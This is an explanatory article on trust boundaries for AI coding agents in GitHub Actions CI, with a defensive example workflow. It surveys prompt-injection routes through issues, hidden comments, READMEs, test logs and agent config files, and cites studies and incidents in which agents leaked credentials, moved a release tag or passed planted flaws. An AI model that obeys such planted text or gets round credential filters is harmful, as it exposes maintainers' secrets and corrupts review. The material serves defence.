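# Trust boundaries in continuous integration for code written by AI agents

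## How an AI agent's code reaches the build pipeline

Continuous integration (CI) is the automated building and testing of proposed changes to a program before its maintainers accept them. Programmers who work on the same code in parallel can break one another's work, and rebuilding and retesting the program after every change catches the breakage while it is still easy to trace. Many projects use the same system to package and publish the finished program, which is why it is also called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

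AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them edit files and run commands, now write much of the code these systems build. On GitHub, the largest code host, agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposals to merge a change) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. The Japanese outlet @IT, in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, put the September figure at 110 million, citing GitHub's yearly survey. It also reported that 90% of pull requests involving an agent merged within two weeks, compared with about 86% of the rest. Most research on the security of agents in CI concerns GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service, so following that research requires knowing the service's vocabulary.

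### From the issue to the pull request

Suppose a date-handling library crashes on 29 February. A user reports the crash by opening an issue, which is a discussion thread attached to the project's repository (the store of its files and their full history). On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue, so the maintainers may not know the user. A maintainer then assigns the issue to an agent.

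Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* describes how Copilot, GitHub's own agent, handles a task. Copilot creates a branch for the task, opens a draft pull request linked to the issue, starts a session in an environment that runs on GitHub Actions, and pushes commits to the branch as it works.

Branch and commit are terms from Git, the program that keeps the project's history. A commit records the project at one moment, with an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the commit before it. The tree is the recorded content, every file and folder as it stood, so two commits can share one tree and differ only in their message or date. A branch is a named line of commits, and the main branch is the one everybody treats as the current state of the project. A patch is a file that records a change as lines added and removed. Its author makes it for a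 particular repository state, called the base commit, and applying the same patch to another base commit can produce a different program. These distinctions matter when somebody has to prove that the change about to enter the main branch is the one that passed the tests.

A fork is a copy of the repository under another account. Contributors who lack write access to the original repository push their work to a fork, then open a pull request to ask the maintainers to merge the latest commit on their branch, called the head commit. A stranger can therefore put any content into a pull request, but only someone with write access to the original repository can merge it.

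### Building a change means running it

The new pull request starts the CI system. In GitHub Actions, a workflow is an automated process that is described in a repository file and starts when an event occurs, such as a new pull request, a new issue or a scheduled time. It consists of jobs, each a series of steps that are either shell commands or ready-made units called actions. The machine that executes a job is called a runner. It is usually a virtual machine that GitHub starts fresh for that job, though a project can supply its own. Steps in the same job share a runner, so they can share files. Separate jobs run on separate machines or in separate containers, so a job passes on a test report or compiled program by storing it as an artifact, a file that another job can download.

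For the date library, the workflow might have one job with four steps: check out the proposed code (copy it onto the runner), install the outside packages it depends on, build it, and run the tests. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that checking out the change doesn't execute any of its code, and that the danger begins when a later step runs something from the working folder.

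Once a pull request reaches the build pipeline, whoever wrote it can influence what the runner does. The pull request can add tests, which the runner will execute along with the others, and it can rewrite the build scripts. GitHub Security Lab points out that code can run even before the build starts, because npm, the package manager for JavaScript, lets packages include scripts that run at installation. A change that only adds a dependency can therefore execute code on the runner. Configuration files are another way to run code, and GitHub's documentation for its CodeQL scanner refers readers to a catalogue of others.

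Nobody can close all these openings one at a time, because the pipeline has to run the change to test it. A test suite can't check how the new date code handles 29 February without executing that code. GitHub Security Lab says a workflow can safely handle a stranger's change as passive data, for example by searching its text or comparing it with the old version, but this does not test whether the change works.

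GitHub treats its own agent, Copilot, like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so by default workflows do not run on Copilot's pull requests until a person approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March a setting that lets administrators remove this requirement. GitHub warns that skipping the approval may allow unreviewed code from Copilot to gain write access to the repository. Skipping it is still tempting, because an agent that needs test results to correct its own work must otherwise stop and wait for a person each time.

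### Review, merge and release

After the tests pass and a reviewer reads and approves the change, somebody merges it into the main branch. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot's pull requests need human approval before the merge, and the developer who asked for the change cannot give that approval. Later, another workflow builds a release from the main branch and uploads it to a package registry. Other people's programs fetch the release from there, often without anyone checking it.

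These last stages need credentials. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a repository token, a password-like string that lets the job act on the repository. The token works only on that repository and expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own runners. A secret is a sensitive value that maintainers store with GitHub for their workflows, such as the key for publishing to a package registry. A workflow can read a secret only if its file explicitly includes it, as GitHub's *Secrets* explains. GitHub also hides secrets in the logs, but it does not guarantee this because a program can transform a secret before printing it.

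A job that only tests the date library may need no secrets and no permission to change the repository, while a job that merges or publishes needs a credential that lets it do so. Combining the two in one job is risky because everything in an action shares a single trust domain by default. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which sets out the security design of the company's own agent product, explains that credentials sit in environment variables and configuration files visible to every process on the virtual machine, which would include a test the agent has just written.

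### The agent as author and as reader

The agent has two roles on this path. As an author, it writes code that a runner will execute. Any harm then comes from the code, as it would if a human had written it. The runner executes the code the same way whether an outsider manipulated the agent or the agent made a mistake on its own.

An AI agent reads text that strangers can write: issues and their comments, pull-request descriptions, files on a contributor's branch, and web pages it looks up. This text can cause harm even if none of the stranger's code runs, because the model may follow it as if it were an instruction from the operator. Such text is called a prompt injection. Willison (2025), who coined the term, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the operator's instructions and the stranger's text end up in one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes,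 and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Newer models are better at resisting instructions in pull-request descriptions, but Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found in *GitInject* that several were still vulnerable to instructions in files that the agent's software loads as project instructions.

The date library example combines the two roles. The agent reads a stranger's issue, which influences the code it writes, and that code then runs on a runner. The stranger doesn't have permission to commit to the repository, but has got the agent to commit code to it.

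Many projects also run an agent inside their own workflows, where it reviews pull requests, labels issues or investigates failing tests. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls these agentic workflows. The agent may inherit all of the workflow's access, including the files on the runner, the token's permissions and credentials for outside services. Even when it only reads a stranger's pull request to review it, it may hold a powerful token.

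Such reading can lead to data theft when the agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A stranger's text can then direct the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to get the data off the machine.

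Isbarov and colleagues point out that an agent in a CI workflow can easily combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The private data are the repository token and any secrets the agent can reach. The untrusted text is the material the agent is there to process. Even an ordinary review comment can carry data out, because an attacker can read it on the page if the repository is public.

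The trifecta understates the danger in CI because it covers only theft. An agent with write permission can also do damage without sending any data out, by altering the repository or by telling the maintainers that a flawed change is sound. GitHub notes that even an agent with no secrets can flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests.

### What the attacker can do, and what is at stake

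Isbarov and colleagues assume the attacker is a remote stranger who can open issues, comment and submit pull requests from a fork, but cannot push to the main branch, read secrets or use an administrator's credentials. Wang and colleagues also rule out changes to workflow files and repository settings. This means the attacker cannot change the workflow file on the main branch, but a pull request may still contain any file, including an edited workflow or new instructions for the agent. For the ordinary pull-request trigger, GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge that contains the stranger's version. That is why it gives such runs from forks a read-only token and withholds other secrets.

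The attacker has four targets: credentials, the main branch, releases, and the soundness of review. Credentials give access to other systems. A bad change becomes part of the project when it enters the main branch, and releases deliver it to everyone who installs the program. Review is sound if an approval shows that a competent reviewer looked at the change and found it acceptable. This target is the easiest to overlook because an attacker can corrupt a review without stealing or breaking anything.

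Both papers assume that the CI platform itself is secure, meaning that nobody breaks into GitHub or compromises the runner. Isbarov and colleagues also study only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. Requiring approval blocks the attacks if the maintainer refuses, but the workflow is exposed again if the maintainer approves it.

In the threat model for its agent product, GitHub treats the agent, rather than a stranger, as the threat. It assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it should not, communicate over unintended channels and abuse the legitimate ones. This assumption is more demanding and probably better to design around, because engineers do not have to predict what will make the agent misbehave. In CI, it means treating every untrusted job (one that runs the agent or the code it proposed) as if an attacker already controlled it.

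Agentic workflows are common enough for this to matter. Isbarov and colleagues report that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned roughly 30,300 workflow files that reference Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made unit for running its agent in a workflow. About 2,200 files referenced OpenAI's Codex Action, and about 1,600 referenced Google's Gemini CLI Action. Some of these files are probably abandoned, and others may tightly restrict the agent they reference. Wang and colleagues used a different collection method and found 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories, so a typical repository in their collection has only one or two.

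Three protections address this threat. The first is to separate jobs, which limits what the agent's code can reach while it runs. The untrusted job gets no credential worth stealing, and the privileged job, which holds a credential that can change the repository, publish a release or reach another system, does not run the unchecked code. The second is to check a hash, a short fingerprint computed from content. An attacker might swap the change as it passes between jobs or after the tests, and the hash shows whether the change about to be applied is the one that passed the tests and that a person approved. The third is to block edits to trust-control files, which set what the pipeline runs, who must approve a change or what instructions the agent follows. This keeps a change from rewriting the rules the pipeline will use to check it.

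## How text in a repository can steer the agent

The person or organization that set up the agent, called the operator, gives the language model standing instructions. The task and its material follow in the user turn, where a user's messages normally go, and models generally give this text less weight than the operator's instructions. A stranger's text is therefore more dangerous in the operator's instructions than in the user turn. Where it ends up depends on how the maintainers wrote the workflow and which files the agent's software loads.

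### Issue and pull-request text

A workflow that sorts new issues typically contains a prompt with placeholders for the issue's title and body, which GitHub fills with what the person opening the issue wrote. Agents that review pull requests take in more text. According to Microsoft (2026), Anthropic's reviewing agent can read a pull request's title, description, comments and changed lines.

Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a December 2025 disclosure by the security company Aikido, describes an early public case in Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. A workflow there used an agent to sort issues. The agent had a key for Google's models, a Google Cloud token and a repository token that could change issues and pull requests. It could run only four kinds of command, but one of them edited issues. Aikido tested a private copy of the workflow with test credentials. When given an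 issue containing planted instructions, the agent copied two of the credentials into the issue, where anyone could have read them if the project had been public. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

The maintainers' one precaution was to pass the title and body through environment variables. This prevents an older attack in which the shell executes a stranger's text as a command, but it doesn't stop the text from steering the model, which still reads it. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also said that at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same pattern, though it acknowledged that only some workflows had a confirmed exploit path.

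Text from a pull request can end up in the system prompt, where operator instructions belong. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan found Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review putting the pull-request title there. The agent then published its own credentials as review findings. Guan also attacked Copilot by hiding instructions in an issue's HTML comment. GitHub stores such comments but never displays them, so a maintainer would see an ordinary report and assign it to the agent. Copilot leaked four credentials despite an environment filter, a secret scanner and a network firewall, because it could still push to the repository.

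Sources disagree somewhat about whether keeping the stranger's text out of the prompt helps. Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only the issue number and letting it fetch the text through restricted commands. Daelman found that an attacker who could trigger Claude Code Action under its most permissive setting could almost always obtain a privileged token, even when Claude fetched the text itself. The command restrictions probably provide most of the recommended design's protection, since the model still reads the same text.

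### Code, documentation and logs

An agent also reads text written by strangers when it opens a file or runs a command. Nobody has presented this text as an instruction, but the agent may have good reason to act on it. A README, a repository's introductory file, often lists the commands that set up the project, and developers want the agent to run them. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) reports tests in which instructions hidden in README files led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. That is the worst result, so the typical rate may be much lower.

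There is less evidence on code comments. In one of the malicious changes that Isbarov and colleagues gave to AI reviewers, a comment claimed that an unsafe comparison of security tokens was safe. Claude still flagged the flaw when the pull request contained no other manipulation. We can infer little from this about comments written to direct an agent rather than mislead it.

Test logs are a less obvious way to steer an agent. Some projects run an agent that reads test output to repair failing tests, and whoever writes a test can choose what it prints when it fails. Isbarov and colleagues tried this against a repair workflow built on Claude, using the repository owner's account. In all five runs, Claude moved an existing release tag, the label that marks a published version, to a commit that nobody had reviewed. Anyone who fetched that version by its tag would have received the altered code.

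The same attack failed from a fork because the workflow never started. Its start condition depends on a list of pull requests that GitHub leaves empty when the run comes from a fork. Isbarov and colleagues dropped the scenario because it requires permission to push to the original repository, which their attacker lacks. A coding agent often has that permission. If a stranger's issue led an agent like Copilot to write such a test on a branch of the original repository, this condition might not stop the attack. That chain is untested, but it is worth considering for any project that uses one agent to write code and another to repair it.

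### Files loaded as project instructions

Projects give agents standing instructions in files with agreed names: CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's software, AGENTS.md for OpenAI's Codex and GEMINI.md for Google's software. Such a file might explain how to run the tests or which parts of the code to leave alone. Config-file injection is prompt injection through one of these files.

If a stranger adds a CLAUDE.md to a fork of the date library and opens a pull request, the reviewing workflow copies GitHub's trial merge, including the stranger's file, onto the runner. The agent's software starts in that folder and loads the file before the agent looks at the proposed change. Anthropic's action includes an instruction for the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md. Gemini CLI treats GEMINI.md as trusted project memory, and Codex searches the folder tree for AGENTS.md. In each case, the agent gets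 operator-level instructions from a file that no maintainer has accepted and that the agent is supposed to review.

The model can't undo the mistake by checking where the file came from. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once the software has loaded the file, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote. The software assigned the trust because a project's real conventions would be useless if the agent could ignore them.

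The usual defence against malicious pull requests is to avoid GitHub's privileged trigger, which gives a workflow access to the repository's secrets even when the pull request comes from a fork. The ordinary trigger keeps those secrets away from a stranger's code, but the agent has access of its own, and the stranger's file can steer it without running any code. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that the ordinary trigger doesn't reliably prevent theft of the repository token or manipulation of the review, although stealing Google's model key did require the privileged trigger. The token in an ordinary run from a fork is read-only, so on a public project a manipulated review is probably worse than a stolen token.

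Someone has already tried config-file injection outside the laboratory. Datadog, a monitoring company that was one of the targets, reports that an account called hackerbot-claw opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March 2026. The account's profile claimed that it was an AI agent. Most of the techniques listed in Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* were ordinary CI attacks that involved no model, but one pull request altered a CLAUDE.md file that an AI reviewer used. Upwind lists code execution in that case only as potential and records no stolen token.

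A stranger may be able to steer an agent without submitting a file. Novee Security found that in OpenAI's workflow for spotting duplicate issues, one agent run could leave behind a file that manipulated the next agent, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The vendors have fixed the flaws that Novee reported, but Novee found similar setups in more than 100 public repositories.

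### Attacks in live workflows

GitInject, a testing framework built by Isbarov and colleagues at Virginia Tech and the AI Sequrity Company, uses GitHub itself to test attacks on AI agents. For each run, it creates a public repository, installs a real workflow, plants the attack and opens the issue or pull request that triggers the agent. After the workflow finishes, it inspects the result and deletes the repository. If an attack would leave a trace, such as a leaked token in a comment, a program checks for it through GitHub's interface. Manipulated reviews leave no such trace, so a Gemini model judged them and the researchers read every verdict.

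The tests covered eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, whose agent ran on OpenAI's models). The workflows came from the vendors' published examples, except that Google's used the privileged trigger instead. Of the 23 combinations of scenario and workflow tested, 15 succeeded against at least one model. Each attack ran five times per model, and on GitHub all five runs had the same result.

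The next table shows the number of successful attacks for each model. It leaves out the Cline workflow and the denial-of-wallet attack, which runs up the owner's bill by making the agent do a lot of paid work.

| Model | Issue or pull-request text | Config file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
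| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every attack in an issue or pull-request body. Two other attacks were placed in config files: one stole a credential, and the other made the reviewer overlook a planted flaw. Seven models complied with both, and the remaining two complied with neither.

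Some attacks might be more persuasive than others, so the researchers also ran paired controls that kept the instruction, model and workflow the same and changed only the delivery route. The seven vulnerable models gave fourteen comparisons. In ten, the attack worked through the config file but not through the pull-request text, and in the other four it worked through both. The clearest example is the theft of Google's model key. All three Gemini models followed the instruction in every run when it was in GEMINI.md and in no run when it was in the pull-request description.

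Wording doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The researchers had another model paraphrase two attacks ten times each and tried the paraphrases on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them worked when placed in the config file, and none worked in the pull-request text.

Unlike the other attacks, denial of wallet succeeded from the pull-request text against Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The attacker fills the description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters and asks for a long answer. The request contains little that a model could recognise as malicious, since it asks for more of the work the model was already going to do. A compliant run against Claude cost the repository owner $1.11. A refusal still cost $0.32, because the provider charges for the text the model reads.

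Config-file injection also worked outside GitHub. The researchers ported two attacks on Claude Code, token theft and review manipulation, to GitLab (another code host) and Hugging Face (a site for sharing models). Both attacks succeeded in all five runs on each platform when the malicious instructions were in CLAUDE.md. When the instructions were in the pull-request text, both attacks failed on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft succeeded in all five runs and the review manipulation in one. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate user text from operator instructions, though they didn't inspect the agent. They wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, so these results don't test either company's own AI products.

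The zeros in the table need some caution. The researchers used the 95% Wilson interval, whose upper end after no successes in *n* runs is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five runs that is 43.4%, so an attack that failed five times could still work about 40% of the time. It would take 73 straight failures to bring the limit below 5%. Similarly, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 56.6%. The researchers told the affected vendors about the attacks before publishing, so some of these results may have changed since.

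Running real workflows was slow, but it revealed successful attacks that simulation missed. The researchers tested three existing benchmarks, which imitate an agent's tools instead of running them, on 69 attack cases with known live results. Fourteen of the attacks had succeeded on GitHub. AgentDojo did best, predicting four of these but raising eight false alarms. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none. Many of the misses occurred because the standard step that copies a repository onto the runner can leave the repository token in a settings file, and a simulated runner has no such file for the agent to read.

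### How many workflows are exposed

GitInject can show that a given workflow is vulnerable, but not how many projects have one like it. Wang and colleagues addressed that question with TaintAWI, a program that reads workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from an untrusted source and tracks where it goes.

TaintAWI first requires a description of each ready-made AI action: which inputs form the prompt, which outputs other steps can use, and whether the action limits who may trigger it. It then turns each workflow into a graph of how data moves between steps and jobs. It follows data from the fields a stranger can write, such as an issue title, to an agent's prompt or, through the model's output, to a later script. Finally, it discards paths blocked by a guard, such as a condition that lets only maintainers start the workflow. An instruction in the prompt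 to ignore injected commands doesn't count as a guard.

Of the 13,392 workflows the researchers collected, 881 had such a path, and 362 of those had an effective guard. TaintAWI flagged the remaining 519. Manual review confirmed 496 as exploitable under the study's threat model, and 343 of these were previously unknown. The researchers formally reported 85 cases to maintainers, who had accepted or fixed 24 by the time of publication.

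The 496 cases are 3.7% of the workflows, and most don't involve a steered agent in the full sense. In 419 of them, a stranger can influence a later script through the model's output. Only 103 expose an agent with its own tools, and the two groups overlap slightly. The stranger's text came from an issue in 86.5% of cases, which makes sense because projects want new issues sorted automatically.

The study's most striking figure is that only 21 of 1,033 AI-assisted actions let maintainers control who may trigger them. It makes the situation look worse than it is, since 301 of the 1,033 turned out to involve no language model at all. The two most popular coding-agent actions, from Anthropic and OpenAI, both have the control. The study's counts also allow a rough comparison between actions with and without it:

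| Action | Controls who may trigger it | Workflows collected | Confirmed cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action (Anthropic) | yes | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| Codex Action (OpenAI) | yes | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| Claude Code Base Action (Anthropic) | no | 227 | 20 | 8.8% |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | no | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| AI Inference (GitHub) | no | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The comparison is not controlled, because people use these actions for different jobs. Several of the disclosed AI Inference cases are also in files with the same name, which suggests that projects copied one flawed template. Still, the gap between Anthropic's two actions is hard to explain without the access control. Only 56 of the 881 workflows had an effective guard that the workflow's author had added.

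According to Daelman, Anthropic's and OpenAI's actions run only for people with write permission by default, but maintainers can open them to everyone with a single setting. OpenAI's repository for Codex used that setting in its issue labeller. GitInject's results also need qualifying, because under the default a stranger's pull request doesn't start Anthropic's or OpenAI's agent, and the config file does no harm unless someone with write permission triggers the review.

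TaintAWI analysed its whole collection in about twelve minutes, including thousands of repositories that nobody could lawfully attack. But it can't show, as live tests can, whether a model would obey the stranger, whether a sandbox would hide the token or whether GitHub would start the workflow at all. In GitInject's log attack, for example, a hidden rule about forks decided the outcome. The live tests, however, cover only a handful of workflows that the researchers picked.

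TaintAWI tracks the fields GitHub supplies with an event, which do not include a CLAUDE.md file in a checked-out branch. Its 496 cases therefore largely leave out the route that worked best in GitInject. For the same reason, the tool would probably miss an agent that receives only an issue number and fetches the text later.

### Attacks that people have planted

Attackers do not necessarily use the flaws that researchers can exploit. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from readers but an agent receives, and found some in about 4.9 million. They used two language models to narrow these to 13,141 candidates, removed text that came from the projects' own templates, and had people review the remaining 5,251 one by one.

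Researchers found 43 attacks in 32 repositories, about one in every 3.3 million items. Eleven were copies of a single bait issue that one account had filed in its own repositories, asking any agent that picked it up to promote the account. The rest look more purposeful. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, and nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which means the attacker had read the project's workflow file. Nineteen attacks were in repositories owned by large technology companies, including Google and OpenAI.

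Attackers can target the code an agent writes. In one case, the owner of a small game bot had a coding agent implement players' requests. One player asked for a new command and, in hidden text, told the agent to add a secret reward whenever anyone used it and to conceal the reward from reviewers. Such an attack steals no credential and produces a working feature that might pass every test.

The census count is a lower bound. It excludes injections in visible text, and one of the census's data sources captured only a small part of GitHub's activity by August 2026. The census also covered README files but not CLAUDE.md and its equivalents. So there is still no count of how often people attempt config-file injection, though at least one account, hackerbot-claw, has attempted it.

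Two thirds of the AI-directed hidden text came from projects that were coordinating their own agents. An agent might post a hidden marker claiming an issue so that other agents leave it alone. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment can post identical markers, so they are an unreliable record of approval.

### Could better models replace pipeline controls?

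Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 both resisted the two config-file attacks that had worked on older models from the same companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Google model in the test, complied with both. Isbarov and colleagues decline to call this a trend because two attacks per model are too few and the test can't separate the effect of a model's ability from that of its training or system prompt.

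All three models have since had successors, and the best later evidence comes from the census. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. A small, fast model carried out 19% of them. HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査* identifies it as GPT-5.6 Luna and reports that the other four models carried out none. Luna belongs to a later series than GPT-5.4, so a higher version number does not guarantee that a model will resist these attacks. A project is also likely to choose a small model to sort thousands of issues cheaply.

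The four perfect scores are encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the 43 failed attacks were independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 8%, and they were not independent, since eleven used the same bait. The attacks were also old text that had not been written for these models. An attacker who tunes the text to one model and can open as many issues as they like has better odds.

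A model also can't always tell from text alone whether an instruction is malicious. A legitimate CLAUDE.md and a malicious one may both contain an instruction for reviewers to leave certain files to another team, which is a normal thing for a project to write. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the file and whether a maintainer accepted it. A script can look that up in the commit history, but the agent's software discards the information when it loads the file. A forged marker in a comment poses the same problem.

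Using a model to screen text before it reaches the agent can overwhelm a maintainer with false alarms. The stronger of the two classifiers in the census labelled 1,019 of the hand-reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It put another 11 real attacks in a milder category. A classifier with more context might do better. Removing the hidden comments was much simpler and stopped every attack in the replay, including those that had worked on the small model, but it would not stop an instruction in visible text.

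Better models help because they resist most of the instructions that strangers now inject through issues and pull requests. But they are a poor substitute for controls in the pipeline, because their failure rate is unknown and can change whenever a project switches to a cheaper model.

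## Keeping untrusted code away from credentials

Even if a model follows an attacker's instructions, it can't leak a credential that its machine never received. Therefore, no job may hold a credential worth stealing if it also runs proposed code or an agent that has read untrusted text.

The harm a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. A read-only repository token exposes the source code of a private project, but reveals almost nothing about a public project that isn't already on its website. A thief can't change the repository with a language model key, but can run up the owner's bill. With a package registry key, a thief can publish a release in the project's name.

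Some products leave credentials on the agent's machine and try to filter them out of what the agent can see or send. This is weaker than separating the agent from the credentials, because the filter has to recognise every copy of a secret the agent can reach, including disguised ones. The Comment and Control disclosure of April 2026 describes how Aonan Guan got agents to publish credentials despite such filters.

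### Three jobs

Suppose the maintainers of the date library want an agent to fix the 29 February crash. The workflow below divides the work into three jobs. A maintainer starts the workflow by hand from the main branch and enters the issue number.

```yaml
on:
  workflow_dispatch:               # a maintainer starts the run
    inputs:
      issue:
        required: true

permissions: {}                    # jobs get only what they list

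jobs:
  propose:                         # UNTRUSTED: runs the agent
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      issues: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false      # leave no token on disk
      - run: ./ci/run-agent.sh > "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
        env:
          ISSUE: ${{ inputs.issue }}
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}   # can only read
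      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: change
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}/change.patch

  test:                            # UNTRUSTED: runs the agent's code
    needs: propose
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
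        with:
          name: change
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}
      - run: |
          git apply "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
          make test

  publish:                         # PRIVILEGED: runs nothing from the change
    needs: test
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: write
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7         # keeps its token, to push
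      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v4
        with:
          name: change
          path: ${{ runner.temp }}
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
        run: |
          git switch -c "agent/$GITHUB_RUN_ID"
          git apply --index "$RUNNER_TEMP/change.patch"
          git -c user.name=bot -c user.email=bot@example.org \
            commit -m "Proposed change"
          git push origin HEAD
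          gh pr create --head "agent/$GITHUB_RUN_ID" \
            --title "Proposed change" --body "Written by an agent"
```

The `permissions` lines limit the repository token. GitHub denies every permission that a list leaves out, and a job's own list replaces the workflow's. If neither the job nor the workflow has a list, the token gets the repository's default permissions, so forgetting the lines can undo the layout. Apache Software Foundation's *Important Security Information for GitHub Actions* compares four triggers and lists the token as usually having write access under all of them except `pull_request`. The `permissions` lines don't affect other secrets, which a job receives only if the workflow file names them, and the file names none for these jobs.

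The `propose` job can read the code and the issue, but it can pass on only a patch. The agent also needs a model, and the key for that model is valuable to an attacker. The workflow depends on a separate proxy to hold the key, so `run-agent.sh` has no access to it.

The `test` job applies the patch and runs the test suite with no more access than the agent had. Running the agent and the tests on one machine wouldn't expose any credentials, but the agent could tamper with the compiler or test tools before the tests started. A fresh runner prevents this, although the proposed code can still interfere with its own tests.

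The `publish` job can write to the repository, so it treats the patch as text. It applies the patch, commits the result and opens a pull request, but it doesn't build, install or test anything. Its commands are in the workflow file because the patch might alter a script kept in the repository. A real project would also check the patch before applying it, since an untrusted job produced it.

The open-source project auto-pr uses a two-part version of this design. One part checks out a newly pushed branch and has a model draft the pull request's title and description, but can't write to the repository. The other checks out only the default branch and opens the pull request through a GitHub App, which gives software its own identity and permissions.

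auto-pr's untrusted part still holds a token for GitHub's model service, so it breaks the strict rule. Its security document calls the risk limited. That seems fair if the token only buys model time, but the project that uses auto-pr may supply a token of its own, and that token might open much more.

### Choosing the trigger

Dividing a workflow into jobs achieves little if the attacker can edit the version of the workflow file that GitHub runs. The trigger determines which version runs. The table compares the three triggers that projects mostly use for pull requests.

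| Trigger | Workflow file comes from | Code checked out by default | Token and secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request`, from a fork | the trial merge | the trial merge | read-only token, no other secrets |
| `pull_request`, from the same repository | the trial merge | the trial merge | token as configured, and any secrets the file names |
| `pull_request_target` | the default branch | the default branch | token that can write, and any secrets the file names |
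| `workflow_run` | the default branch | the default branch | token that can write, and any secrets the file names |

A coding agent often pushes to a branch of the original repository, as the `publish` job above does, and the limits on forks don't apply there. If the agent can edit workflow files, it could add one that reads a secret. Maintainers can guard against this by storing the secret in an environment, a named group of secrets with conditions on its use, such as requiring the run to come from the main branch.

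`pull_request_target` runs the maintainers' workflow on the maintainers' code, so GitHub considers it safe to provide secrets. The usual mistake is to check out the pull request's code instead, often because the tests need access to a private package registry. Building or testing that code then gives its author the same access as the job. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

`workflow_run` starts a workflow when another one finishes. In GitHub's (2020) introductory example, one workflow processes the pull request and stores an artifact, then a privileged workflow analyses the artifact and comments on the pull request. This separates the jobs properly as long as the privileged workflow doesn't run anything it downloads.

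Attackers search for mistakes with `pull_request_target` on a large scale. *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も* (三木, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced a campaign of more than 500 malicious pull requests, which began on 11 March 2026, to six accounts. One account sent over 475 in 26 hours. Most of the targeted projects had taken precautions and lost nothing. Wiz put the success rate below 10%, which could still mean almost 50 successful attacks.

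Since 8 December 2025, GitHub has always taken the workflow file for the privileged trigger `pull_request_target` from the default branch (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025). Previously, it used the branch that the pull request proposed to merge into, so an attacker could choose an old branch that still had a flaw the maintainers had fixed on the main one. GitHub also changed how environments check their branch conditions for pull requests. It now compares the condition with the reference the run executes on instead of the contributor's branch, so a contributor can no longer satisfy the condition by choosing a matching branch name.

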